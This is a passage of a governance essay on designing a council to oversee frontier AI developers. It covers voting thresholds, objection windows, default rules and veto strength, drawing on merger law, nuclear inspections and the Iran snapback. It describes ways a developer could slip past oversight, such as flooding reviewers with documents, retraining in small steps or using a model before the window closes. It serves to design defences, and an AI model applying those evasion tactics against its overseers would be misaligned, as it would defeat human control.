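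Requiring five votes prevents this. Each version would then need three honest signatures, six in all, but there are only five honest members. At least one of them would have to sign both versions and would notice.

Any two groups of *q* members drawn from *n* share at least 2*q* − *n* people. To guarantee that at least one of those people is honest, 2*q* − *n* must be larger than *f*, the number of members acting in bad faith. Since *q* can be at most *n* − *f*, this is possible only if *n* > 3*f*. The results for a council of seven are as follows.

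| Members in bad faith | Votes to require if all see the same evidence | Votes to require if members may see different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 5 or 6 |
| 2 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | No number works |

With three captured members and no shared evidence, the council would have to grow to ten members and require seven votes. A shared record that nobody can alter, if the council can get one, is much less of a burden than adding three honest members.

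These formulas come from computer science. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease (1982) posed the underlying problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, where generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, while traitors among them send different messages to different colleagues. They proved that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the loyal ones can agree despite any number of traitors, because a traitor who sends contradictory orders leaves proof. Engineers call a system Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps working when some of its components behave like these traitors.

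Unlike loyal generals, who obey the procedure, council members have interests of their own. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002), Kfir Eliaz models players who pursue their own interests, except for up to *k* players who may do anything and whose identities nobody knows. He shows that a designer can still implement a broad class of collective decisions if the players all know the relevant facts and *k* is less than half their number minus one. A group of seven can therefore have up to two such unpredictable players.

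Political votes also differ from messages between computers in ways that no formula fixes, because a working computer follows its program but an honest council member can be wrong. With a four-vote threshold, the developer's two allies need to persuade only two of the five undecided members that speed will save lives; a five-vote threshold would require three. The higher threshold ensures that more honest members agree, but it doesn't improve their judgment.

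The number of members acting in bad faith can also change. An engineer can estimate how often a component will break, but a developer can study the voting rules and adapt to them. If it knows it is one vote short, it can try to win over another member, and it may have years and a great deal of money to do so. Strict thresholds can also be abused. A six-vote rule would let two members working for a rival veto every plan, which is acceptable only where refusing is safe.

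The biggest difference is that people often fail together. If each of the seven members independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the probability that more than two are captured is about 2.6%. But if one official appoints all seven, and has a 10% chance of wanting a captured council, the probability is at least 10% whatever the threshold. Madison's advice about appointments and pay therefore matters more here than an extra vote.

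### Whether distrust makes people worse

Critics of Hume's maxim say that treating people as knaves turns some of them into knaves. The economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation but also convey trust in citizens and politicians. Laws that express distrust risk destroying the goodwill that makes people obey when nobody is looking.

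According to Frey and his co-authors in 2001, people who act well for its own sake do so less when they feel that an outside intervention controls them or fails to acknowledge their good intentions. Economists call this crowding out. An intervention that people experience as supportive can strengthen their motivation instead. Frey and a co-author concluded in a survey that crowding effects are real and can, in specific cases, outweigh the ordinary effect of a reward or penalty.

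Frey and colleagues tested the idea on Swiss taxpayers, using figures for all 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. About a third of the cantons gave citizens extensive rights to vote directly on laws, and another third mostly left decisions to representatives. After allowing for differences in income, tax rates, audits and fines, the share of income that taxpayers concealed in the direct democracies was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons. In the representative cantons, it was about 4 points above average.

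This is decent evidence that people who have a say in the rules cheat less. It is much weaker evidence against checks on the powerful, since a referendum is itself a fairly severe check on politicians. The comparison also doesn't rule out that citizens with a stronger sense of duty built more democratic cantons in the first place.

The most famous evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres, charging parents who were at least ten minutes late 10 shekels per child, a little under $3. They removed the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per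 centre each week, calculated from their figures for individual centres.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled when parents were fined for it, and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine, though people often cite the result as proof that money drives out guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Once it was introduced, 10 shekels seemed to be the worst they could expect, and they remembered this after it ended. The two economists didn't claim that every fine has this effect, and thought a very large one would probably stop parents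 coming late at all.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put the day-care situation to people in online surveys and got the opposite result: people expected to be late less when there was a fine. This weakens the original finding somewhat, but survey answers about an imaginary day-care centre are not a close substitute for what 200 families did in real ones.

For AI governance, the day-care study is mainly a warning about small penalties with a known ceiling. A developer that knows the exact fine for a late or misleading report can decide to pay it. A voting threshold puts no price on the forbidden act, so a developer can't get past a five-vote requirement by paying a fine, although it may try to buy the votes.

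When the stakes are high, how much crowding out matters depends on how many abuses the rule stops. In the earlier example, the chance of bad faith was 5%, the possible harm was 100 units and the rule itself caused a loss of 1. Without the rule, the expected loss was 5. If the rule stops nine abuses out of ten, crowding out would have to raise the chance of bad faith from 5% to 40% before the rule did more harm than good. If it stops only half of them, an increase to 8% is enough. So the worst choice may be a rule that offends honest people without stopping dishonest ones. Bohnet and Frey found something similar in a laboratory experiment on contracts. People kept their side of the bargain when enforcement was weak, apparently because they were trustworthy, and when it was strong, but not when it was in between.

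### Screening and escalating sanctions

Pettit, a theorist of domination, argues against designing everything around the knave. Tena-Sánchez (2011) reviews his reasons in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*. Heavy penalties can make people think about selfish options that had never occurred to them. Most library users, for example, never calculate their chance of stealing a book. Heavy penalties also give people reason to think that others are cheating. An employee who has to keep track of their hours under threat of punishment becomes resentful and learns how to leave early unnoticed. Harsh rules may also keep conscientious people from applying for the job.

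Pettit would therefore start with screening, which means removing tempting options and unsuitable people before anyone needs punishing. His example is letting the parties to a lawsuit reject a juror who has an interest in the outcome. This screens people by their position, as does the rule about judges who own shares. Screening can also add missing options, such as a way to complain. After screening, Pettit would use mild sanctions that respect those who already comply, and reserve severe ones for people who repeatedly don't.

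*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out a pyramid of responses that lets a regulator hold severe sanctions in reserve. At the base, where most cases should stay, the regulator tries to persuade. If a company won't comply, the regulator moves up to warnings, then penalties, and at the top it can take away the company's licence to operate. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. The regulator begins by cooperating, retaliates when the company cheats and forgives it once the cheating stops, a strategy game theorists call tit for tat.

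Their case rests partly on Braithwaite's interviews with executives and his observation of inspections in industries such as pharmaceuticals, coal mining and nursing homes. Some businesses spent heavily to comply when the legal risk of refusing was close to zero. One pharmaceutical company kept fairly high standards in a poor country without effective drug regulation. They admit that executives, who have reason to flatter themselves in interviews, often spoke well of their companies' conduct when it was poor. But they conclude that a regulator that only persuades will be exploited by calculating companies, while one that mainly punishes will lose the cooperation of responsible ones and spend its time in court. They also think that a regulator with a severe final sanction will rarely have to use it.

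The pyramid answers much of the crowding-out objection well. A regulator can treat an honest developer with courtesy for years and still be able to shut down a dishonest one. The pyramid suits late reports, incomplete documentation and missed tests, which the regulator will see in time to respond. Tena-Sánchez relays useful refinements from the regulation scholars Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky. These include inspections and audits that trigger the next step almost automatically, which leaves powerful companies less room to lobby for leniency. They also want a margin between the point where the alarm goes off and the point where harm occurs.

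But tit for tat assumes there will be a next round. Its great advantage against a company that always cheats is that the regulator loses only once before retaliating. If the company gains irreversible control of a decisive technology in that round, the regulator never gets to use the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. Gunningham and Grabosky concede that escalation is a bad strategy where a violation could cause irreversible and catastrophic loss, and recommend using several safeguards at once instead. Braithwaite accepts the exception, and gives the example of a hijacker who is killing hostages. A police marksman with a clear shot shouldn't wait to see whether persuasion works.

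The council should therefore use both approaches, for different decisions. If a developer files a report late, it should first get a polite letter. If it wants to use a model that could give it a permanent lead, it should need five votes before it starts, whatever its record. Honest people will find that requirement easier to accept when it applies to everyone in the same position. For example, two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, and because the rule applies to all launch officers, few are likely to take it as a sign of personal distrust.

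### Whether any institution could hold

All of these designs depend on an institution strong enough to enforce them. On a more pessimistic view, no institution will be strong enough once AI widens the advantage of those who control it. A company already understands its own systems better than any official does and changes them faster than a legislature can write rules. With better AI it could also find loopholes, lobby more effectively and supply the advice officials rely on. Competitors who disliked these methods would have to copy them or fall behind. Eventually the company would in effect write the rules itself, and a design meant to restrain the worst participant would fail to do so.

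The closest thing to a test is a comparison by Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, of six arrangements that already exist. They are the use of risk-scoring software in American criminal sentencing, the regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost put the same six questions to each, and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing against written criteria:

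- legitimacy: does the arrangement justify its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could accept?
- accountability: can an independent body see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
- corrigibility: can outsiders correct or halt the AI system?
- non-domination: can affected people effectively contest decisions?
- subsidiarity: do decisions rest at the lowest level that can handle them?
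- resilience: does the arrangement keep working when part of it fails?

| | Sentencing software | FDA medical devices | EU AI Act | Nuclear inspections | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
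| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost includes nuclear inspections only as a model for AI. If the other five cases are ordered from the smallest gap in ability between the AI and its overseers to the largest, the numbers of strained or failing ratings are three, one, three, four and six. This gives the pessimists some support, but there is hardly a trend without the voluntary commitments, which are weak by design. Rost acknowledges that the cases with the most capable AI also tend to have the youngest and weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether the AI's capability or the weak institutions cause the trouble.

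The ratings also come from one person, Rost, who devised the framework and flags three of them as borderline. A fourth looks odd if the concern is bad faith. Voluntary commitments rate higher on corrigibility than the UK institute because developers can correct their own systems, but others benefit from that ability only if the developer is honest. Rost was measuring how far AI outstrips its overseers, and a study of how far people can deceive them might have produced different ratings. He does observe that the UK institute's accountability depends on cooperation and makes no provision for an adversary. The institute can't compel disclosure or block a release, so it has no tougher measures to escalate to.

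Still, the FDA's record counts against the claim that every institution must lose. It has the fewest weak ratings of the six, even though the devices it regulates are more sophisticated than sentencing software, and it has the legal power to recall products. It can also approve in advance the range of changes a manufacturer may make to an AI device, and any change outside that range requires a new review. This would help with the imaginary developer who retrained its model every day and never crossed a threshold it had set itself, because someone else would have approved the threshold.

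Rost suggests that corrigibility and resilience depend more on good institutional design than legitimacy and non-domination do, because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. A voting threshold doesn't require that understanding either. However, the FDA has not yet authorised a medical device based on generative AI, the kind of AI that frontier developers build, and none of the six cases pairs a strong institution with a frontier model. The pessimistic claim is therefore untested, and a fair test might come too late to be useful. If the claim holds for developers that already have a decisive lead, the council and its five-vote rule would have to be in force before any developer gains one.

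## How long others have to object

A five-vote rule protects nobody if the developer can start using its model before the council has read the file. American merger law had this weakness until 1976. Companies could complete a purchase before officials heard about it, then defend it in court for years. Baer (1996), then head of the competition bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the example of El Paso, a gas company that bought a potential rival. After seven years, the Supreme Court ruled for the government and ordered El Paso to sell the company "without delay", but the sale took another ten years.

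In 1969 the FTC started a scheme for companies to report mergers in advance. It did little good because the FTC couldn't make them wait while it investigated. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers, but it asked a court to halt the deal before trial in only 50 of those cases. Once two companies had combined their staff and technology, a later government victory often achieved little. Baer cites a study that judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases it covered. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies give notice of large mergers and wait before completing them.

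### The parts of a decision window

The act's waiting period is a decision window. Every decision window has six parts: the event that triggers it, the event that starts its clock, its length, who may extend it, what happens by default when it closes, and any exception for emergencies. The table lists these parts for American merger review, based on the statute's text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 18a* and the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

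| Part | American merger review |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A purchase that takes the buyer's total holding in a company above a set value ($126.4 million for most of 2025), with some exemptions |
| Start of the clock | The authorities receive completed notifications, usually from both companies |
| Length | 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales |
| Extension | The authorities can demand more information, which prolongs the wait; beyond that, only a court can extend it |
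| Default | The companies may complete the deal |
| Emergency exception | No general one, but the authorities can end the wait early |

Much of the law's effect comes from the authorities' power to extend the wait. Before the 30 days are up, they can send a "second request" for documents. The companies then can't complete the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied, unless they agree a different timetable with the authorities. If the request arrives on day 30 and the companies take 90 days to answer it, they can't complete the deal before day 150. El Paso profited from every year of delay, but under the new law companies that delay postpone their own deal. Baer reported that officials got cooperation they rarely saw when they investigated completed mergers. He was praising his own agency's programme, but the companies' incentive to cooperate is clear.

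A deadline for reporting something that has already happened is not a decision window, because the event can no longer be prevented. If a company must tell the state about an accident within three days, the state hears about it sooner than it otherwise might, and may be able to prevent the next one.

### Fitting the work into the window

A decision window is useful only if objectors have time to notice the decision, assess it and act before the window closes. The developer also can't be allowed to do anything irreversible while the window is open.

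Suppose the developer tells the council on day 0 that it wants to use its new model for AI research, and delivers the last of the documents on day 10. The council's experts need 21 days to assess them, and the council then needs 7 days to meet and vote, so it can decide on day 38. If the council has 30 days to object from the first notice, the window closes on day 30, a day before the experts finish and 8 days before the vote. Starting the 30 days when the documents are complete moves the deadline to day 40, 2 days after the vote.

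The starting point also affects the developer's incentive to gather documents quickly. If the clock starts at first notice, each day the developer spends gathering them leaves the council one less day to review them. Starting the clock when the documents are complete gives the developer a reason to hurry, because any delay then holds up the developer instead.

Two spare days leave little room for delay. If the experts found on day 31 that they needed another week of tests, they would finish on day 38 and the council couldn't vote until day 45. The council therefore needs the power to extend the window, with a limit on how often it can do so without a court's permission.

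The danger should set the maximum length of the window. The best worked-out example comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The agency estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and uses that estimate to decide how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. The conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

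| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals show how to derive an inspection schedule from the speed of the threat. They differ from decision windows because a country planning a diversion gives no notice, and they cover only material that inspectors know about, so hidden sites are a separate problem. The principle is also hard to follow in practice. A country with plutonium metal might make the parts in ten days, so an inspector who met the one-month goal could still arrive too late. The ten-day estimate leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon,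 which gives inspectors somewhat longer. Even so, the schedule leaves little or no time to respond for the most dangerous material, presumably because weekly inspections would be very expensive.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. A council would need to know how long a developer could use a model for research before its lead became permanent, if that can happen. That time might be years or a few weeks, and it could shrink as models improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. People would not think any faster, and most institutions would keep their usual schedules.

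If 38 days turned out to be too long, the council could start earlier. The developer could give notice before it begins training a frontier model. While the model trains, the council could prepare for the tests by choosing the testers, arranging their access and deciding which results would rule out the plan. If this saved 14 of the 21 days of assessment, the council could decide 14 days after receiving the final documents instead of 28.

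### How bad faith uses up the time

The simplest way to cut the time others have to object is to give late or partial notice. California's attorney general tried to prevent this in a 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI over its conversion to a new corporate structure. Under the memorandum, a notice that lacks required information doesn't count as filed, and one that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend counts from the next business day. OpenAI therefore can't use up two days of the window by filing on a Friday night.

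Merger law goes further. If officials find that a company left a required document out of its original filing, the waiting period counts as never having begun, according to *During the Initial Waiting Period*. Officials have found such omissions several times while reading the answers to a second request. The rule is a strong deterrent, because a company that hides a document can't be sure the waiting period has ended. Even so, the FTC reports that Amedisys, a home health company, became liable for a $1.1 million penalty after the Justice Department accused it of falsely certifying that it had fully answered a second request. The department also accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents, in a case that was still pending when the FTC published its report.

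An overseer can abuse the same rule by calling every notice incomplete. American law therefore lets a company file what it has and explain why it can't supply the rest. If a company thinks a second request is unduly burdensome, or that it has already complied, it can petition a senior official who isn't responsible for the case. A council could adopt a similar rule and give itself, say, five days to list what is missing from a notice.

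A developer can also send far too many documents instead of withholding them. It might deliver 500,000 pages of test logs on day 10 and truthfully claim that the file is complete. The 21 days of assessment would then pass before the experts found the pages that mattered. The developer should have to provide an index and a signed summary of the results that count against its plan. The council should be able to extend the window if there are too many documents to review in time, and it also needs money to hire more people to read them. Under the California agreement, the attorney general can hire experts to review a notice, and OpenAI's nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs.

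A developer can avoid triggering the objection window by moving in small steps, like the imaginary company that retrained its model daily and never crossed its own threshold. Merger law handles this by counting the buyer's total holding, including shares held by its affiliates. A company buying a rival's shares in $20 million lots would have crossed the 2025 threshold with its seventh purchase and would have had to file before making it, assuming both companies were large enough for the law to apply. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when a country removes a little material at a time. They compare how much material should be present with how much is actually there, over a whole accounting period.

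For AI, the rule could compare a model with the version the council last approved rather than with the previous day's version. The developer would have to give new notice after a set increase in any of three things: the computing power used for retraining, the model's scores on outside tests, or the number of systems it could control. A model's abilities are harder to add up than kilograms of plutonium, so a developer would have some room to dispute the figures.

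The rules must also specify what the developer may do while it waits. Merger lawyers call it gun-jumping when a buyer starts running a company before the waiting period ends. In one recent case, the FTC alleged that the oil company EP Energy had let its buyer and an affiliate take over significant parts of its daily operations, and the companies agreed to pay $5.6 million. An AI developer could do much the same by connecting the model to its research systems on day 12 and calling it testing. When the council voted on day 40, the model would already have been connected for about a month.

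Notice periods work only if ignoring them has consequences. In January 2025 the American government dismissed a number of inspectors general without giving Congress the notice that the law required. The maximum fine for breaking the US premerger notification rules was $53,088 a day in 2025, or about $19 million a year. A frontier developer might willingly pay that for early use of its best model, much as parents in Haifa paid a 10-shekel fine to pick up their children late from day care. Someone needs the power to switch off the model's access until the notice period ends.

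### What silence should mean

If nobody has acted when the window closes, the default determines whether the decision goes ahead, by counting silence as either consent or refusal.

On the council, whether silence means refusal or consent can matter more than one vote either way. If silence means refusal and approval takes five votes, the developer needs its two allies and three of the five undecided members. If silence means consent and stopping the plan takes five votes, all five undecided members must vote to stop it, because the allies won't. The plan then goes ahead if any of those five is ill, unsure or still reading on the last day.

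Whether silence should count as consent or refusal when the council misses its deadline depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose the council misses its deadline in one case out of five. As in the earlier example, 5% of developers act in bad faith, and each of these that goes ahead does 100 units of harm. If silence means consent, missed deadlines lead to an expected 1 unit of harm per case (0.2 × 0.05 × 100). If silence means refusal, the council wrongly holds up an honest developer in 19% of cases. Refusal is the better default as long as each of these delays does less than about 5.3 units of harm. If a bad-faith developer would do only 10 units of harm, that threshold falls to about 0.5 units, and consent will often be better.

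This calculation assumes that missed deadlines are accidental, but a developer in bad faith can cause them. If it sends the council so many documents that the council fails to decide in time three times in five, the expected loss under consent triples to 3 units. Refusal is then better unless the loss from a hold-up exceeds about 16 units. Under refusal, overloading the council only delays the developer's own plan.

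Merger review treats silence as consent, which seems reasonable because few deals prompt a closer look. In fiscal year 2025 the authorities could have issued second requests for 1,944 reported deals and did so for 41, about 2%. Requiring signed approval for the rest would delay many harmless deals, and the authorities can still sue after a deal goes through. But El Paso shows that a later lawsuit may accomplish little, and it would accomplish even less against a developer with an irreversible lead. For the few decisions that could create such a lead, silence should mean refusal, as it would under proposals to require government approval before a model's release.

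If a plan is refused whenever the council fails to vote, a rival with friends on the council could block it by keeping members away from the meeting, and a government could stop all AI research by leaving seats empty. The council should therefore have a duty to vote by the closing date, and the developer should be able to appeal quickly to a court if it doesn't. The court should be able to order a vote but not to approve the plan by default, because default approval would give the developer a reason to keep members away too.

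### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, shows how much can depend on a default. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto a resolution, so the negotiators determined whose veto would matter when they chose what would happen if the Council passed no resolution.

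Participants in the Iran nuclear deal sat on a commission that reviewed each proposed sale of certain nuclear-related goods to Iran. Under the procedure published by the UN Security Council (2016), the commission's recommendation took effect after five working days unless the Council passed a resolution rejecting it. A single permanent member could veto that resolution and let the recommendation take effect.

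They did the reverse for the return of sanctions, in a mechanism diplomats called snapback. Under the procedure UN News (2025) describes, any participant could notify the Council that another had significantly broken its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief, and if it didn't, the old sanctions came back automatically. If no member proposed such a resolution within 10 days, the Council's president had to propose one, according to a draft text in the Jewish Virtual Library, so Iran's friends couldn't prevent a vote by doing nothing. Russia and China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but their vetoes couldn't stop the old ones from returning, and Britain, France or the United States could veto the continued relief.

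France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reported that they planned to use the 30 days to negotiate and offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. No agreement followed, and on 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned late on 27 September, according to the European statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025).

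Nobody had to use a veto, because the relief had too few supporters. The default still mattered a great deal, because if the Europeans had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, their nine votes would have been enough to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

The dispute was over what could trigger snapback. Britain argued that a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated argued that one participant first had to formally refer its complaint about another. China blamed the crisis on America's withdrawal from the deal. After the vote on 26 September, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and Iran's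 foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A similar dispute had arisen in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council replied that the United States was no longer a participant and had no right to do so.

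Snapback worked as designed inside the Security Council, since no single country could block it. But it couldn't make the countries that rejected the trigger enforce the sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran responded by moving to suspend a new agreement with the IAEA, so the penalty put inspections at risk. An AI council with automatic defaults should name somebody in advance who can rule within a few days on whether a notice is valid. It should also avoid penalties that a developer can answer by shutting out the council's inspectors.

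### The clocks that AI developers face

Few of the time limits in current AI governance are decision windows.

| Arrangement | Time | What starts the clock | Decision window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of a safety incident | No, a reporting deadline |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | No, a reporting deadline |
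| OpenAI's agreement with California | 21 days | The attorney general receives complete notice of certain corporate changes | Yes, but not for decisions about models |
| Anthropic's pledge on internal research use | 14 days | Anthropic finishes training a qualifying model | No, because no outsider has a right to object |

A Californian developer that discovers a critical incident on 1 March normally has until 16 March to report it, and might use the model throughout that time. New York's 72-hour deadline is better for an official who wants to limit the damage, but it doesn't give anyone a say before the developer acts. A legislature could make either deadline more useful by linking it to a decision window, for example by requiring the developer to suspend the relevant use after a serious incident and give notice before resuming it.

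OpenAI's agreement with California gives the state's attorney general time to object to some decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the business arm, a change to its mission, or an amendment that materially weakens the nonprofit's special shares, including its right to appoint directors. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of California. The agreement does not require notice to the attorney general before OpenAI trains a model, releases it or uses it internally, even if the model is far more capable than earlier ones and OpenAI is using it to build the next one.

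Even for corporate changes, the window may be too short. Twenty-one days would cover the assessment in the council example but leave no time to go to court. The attorney general can demand more information, but if the notice was already complete, the agreement doesn't expressly extend the 21 days. If the attorney general doesn't respond, the nonprofit may consent. The agreement also doesn't expressly give the attorney general a veto, so an objection would have to rest on the state's general powers over charities. Delaware's attorney general obtained a promise of "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

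At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough, and the committee must choose to step in. The agreement sets no minimum time for the committee to examine a model before release, so it might get months or an afternoon.

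### Rivals who don't wait

The honest leader's complaint about rivals outside the rules is especially pressing when the rules make her wait. A 40-day wait uses up almost half her lead if she is 90 days ahead, and could put her behind if she is 30 days ahead. Rivals that face the same waiting period don't gain in this way, because they must wait too.

Waiting can also hurt people directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The delay may have been partly due to a requirement that the FDA publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days in advance. An overseer can reduce this harm by ending the wait early for harmless cases, but it may not do so. In the three fiscal years before 2025, American merger authorities granted 8 of 2,983 requests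 to end the wait early. In fiscal year 2025, they granted 265 of 911.

A council can't waive the objection window whenever a developer warns about a rival, because a developer seeking dominance would give the same warning. Much of the evidence would be secret, and some rival will nearly always be close enough to make the warning plausible. A short exception that expires on its own and leads to a review would be better.

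Suppose the developer learns that criminals are about to attack hospital computers, and that its unreleased model could find the weaknesses first. Four of the seven council members could allow it to use the model for that task alone, for seven days, with a complete record of what the model does. The developer couldn't train a successor or release the model during that time. On day seven its permission would end unless five members voted to renew it. Afterwards, people who had no part in granting the exception would check whether the emergency was real and whether the developer had kept to the task. If the developer had invented the emergency, it would lose the right to ask for another exception.

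Whether an exception ends on time depends largely on who can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American state of emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have continued it for more than four decades. The expiry date has been a weak limit because the president both holds the emergency powers and decides whether to keep them.

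Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that any international project to build AGI should begin under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years. The countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat began this way. By the time of the renegotiation, people would know more about what permanent arrangements should look like. But the same note describes how the leading project could become so powerful that it could choose whether to give power back. The agreement to renegotiate might then be unenforceable.

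An exception should therefore end through something the developer doesn't control. For instance, an independent body could hold some of the credentials needed to run the model, and those credentials would expire on day seven. This wouldn't help if the developer could gain a permanent lead by using the model for seven days, or could secretly copy it onto its own computers. If seven days might be enough to gain such a lead, the council shouldn't grant an exception at all, and would have to accept the risk that a rival who never asked permission gains it first.

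## How much force an objection should carry

Suppose the council has enough time and its experts finish on schedule. Two of the five undecided members conclude that the developer's plan is dangerous, but the other three side with the developer's two allies, giving the plan the five votes it needs. The two objectors' remaining options depend on how much force the rules give a minority's objection. An objector is a person or body whose role includes the right to dissent. If that dissent is only advisory, others must hear or record the objection, but the developer can go ahead. Binding dissent would stop the plan unless someone overrode it through a set procedure.

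### From a note in the minutes to an absolute veto

An objection can carry anything from a right to be heard to the power to stop a plan permanently, with several levels in between. At each level, a dominance-seeker would have to get past other people's objections, but could also use their own to obstruct other people.

| Type of objection | Effect | How a dominance-seeker gets past it | How it could use the power itself |
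|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Goes into the minutes | Ignores it and keeps the minutes secret | Fills the record with complaints about a rival |
| Public answer required | The decision-maker must publish a reply | Publishes a vague or misleading reply | Buries a rival or regulator in objections |
| Referral | A higher body must consider the decision | Wins over the higher body | Moves a case from an honest body to a friendlier one |
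| Delaying objection | Stops the decision for a fixed time | Waits, or prepares in secret meanwhile | Holds a rival back while it moves ahead |
| Veto with an override | Stops the decision unless, say, a larger majority overrules it | Wins over enough people to override it | Blocks new rules for as long as its friends can prevent an override |
| Absolute veto | Stops the decision for good | Wins over, replaces or bypasses the objector | Blocks every attempt to take power away from it |

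Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent. An American president can veto a bill, but two-thirds of each house of Congress can override the veto. An objection once carried much more force in Poland's parliament, where from 1652 a single deputy could end a session and void everything it had passed. Polish nobles valued this as protection against a tyrannical king, but foreign powers, particularly Russia, paid deputies to use it against reforms. Under Augustus III, who reigned for almost thirty years, only one session passed any laws.

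The Polish deputies could do so much damage because each of them could act alone. If up to two of the council's seven members may be acting in bad faith, they can use any power that requires only one or two members without persuading an honest one. This is tolerable if the power is to make the developer answer an objection in public, since an honest developer loses only a few days writing the answer. Stopping a plan should take at least three members, as it already does under the five-vote rule, because three refusals leave only four votes in favour. A short delay is a harder case. The council might let two members delay a plan once, for two weeks, and accept that two friends of a rival could use this power too.

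### When advice is enough

Advisory dissent can change a decision by giving new information to decision-makers who are willing to listen. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's internal security systems could not order the company to do anything, but a company that wants secure systems has good reason to fix the holes he found.

A developer that ignores a public objection may lose staff, customers or political support. If those losses would be large enough, the objection can influence even a developer that doesn't care whether the objectors are right.

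Suppose the plan is worth 10 units to the developer if it goes ahead at once. Each month of delay lowers that value by 1 unit, because rivals catch up. Going ahead despite a public objection lowers it by another 6 units, and dropping the plan is worth nothing.

| | Go ahead at once | Go ahead after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the plan | 10 | 5 |
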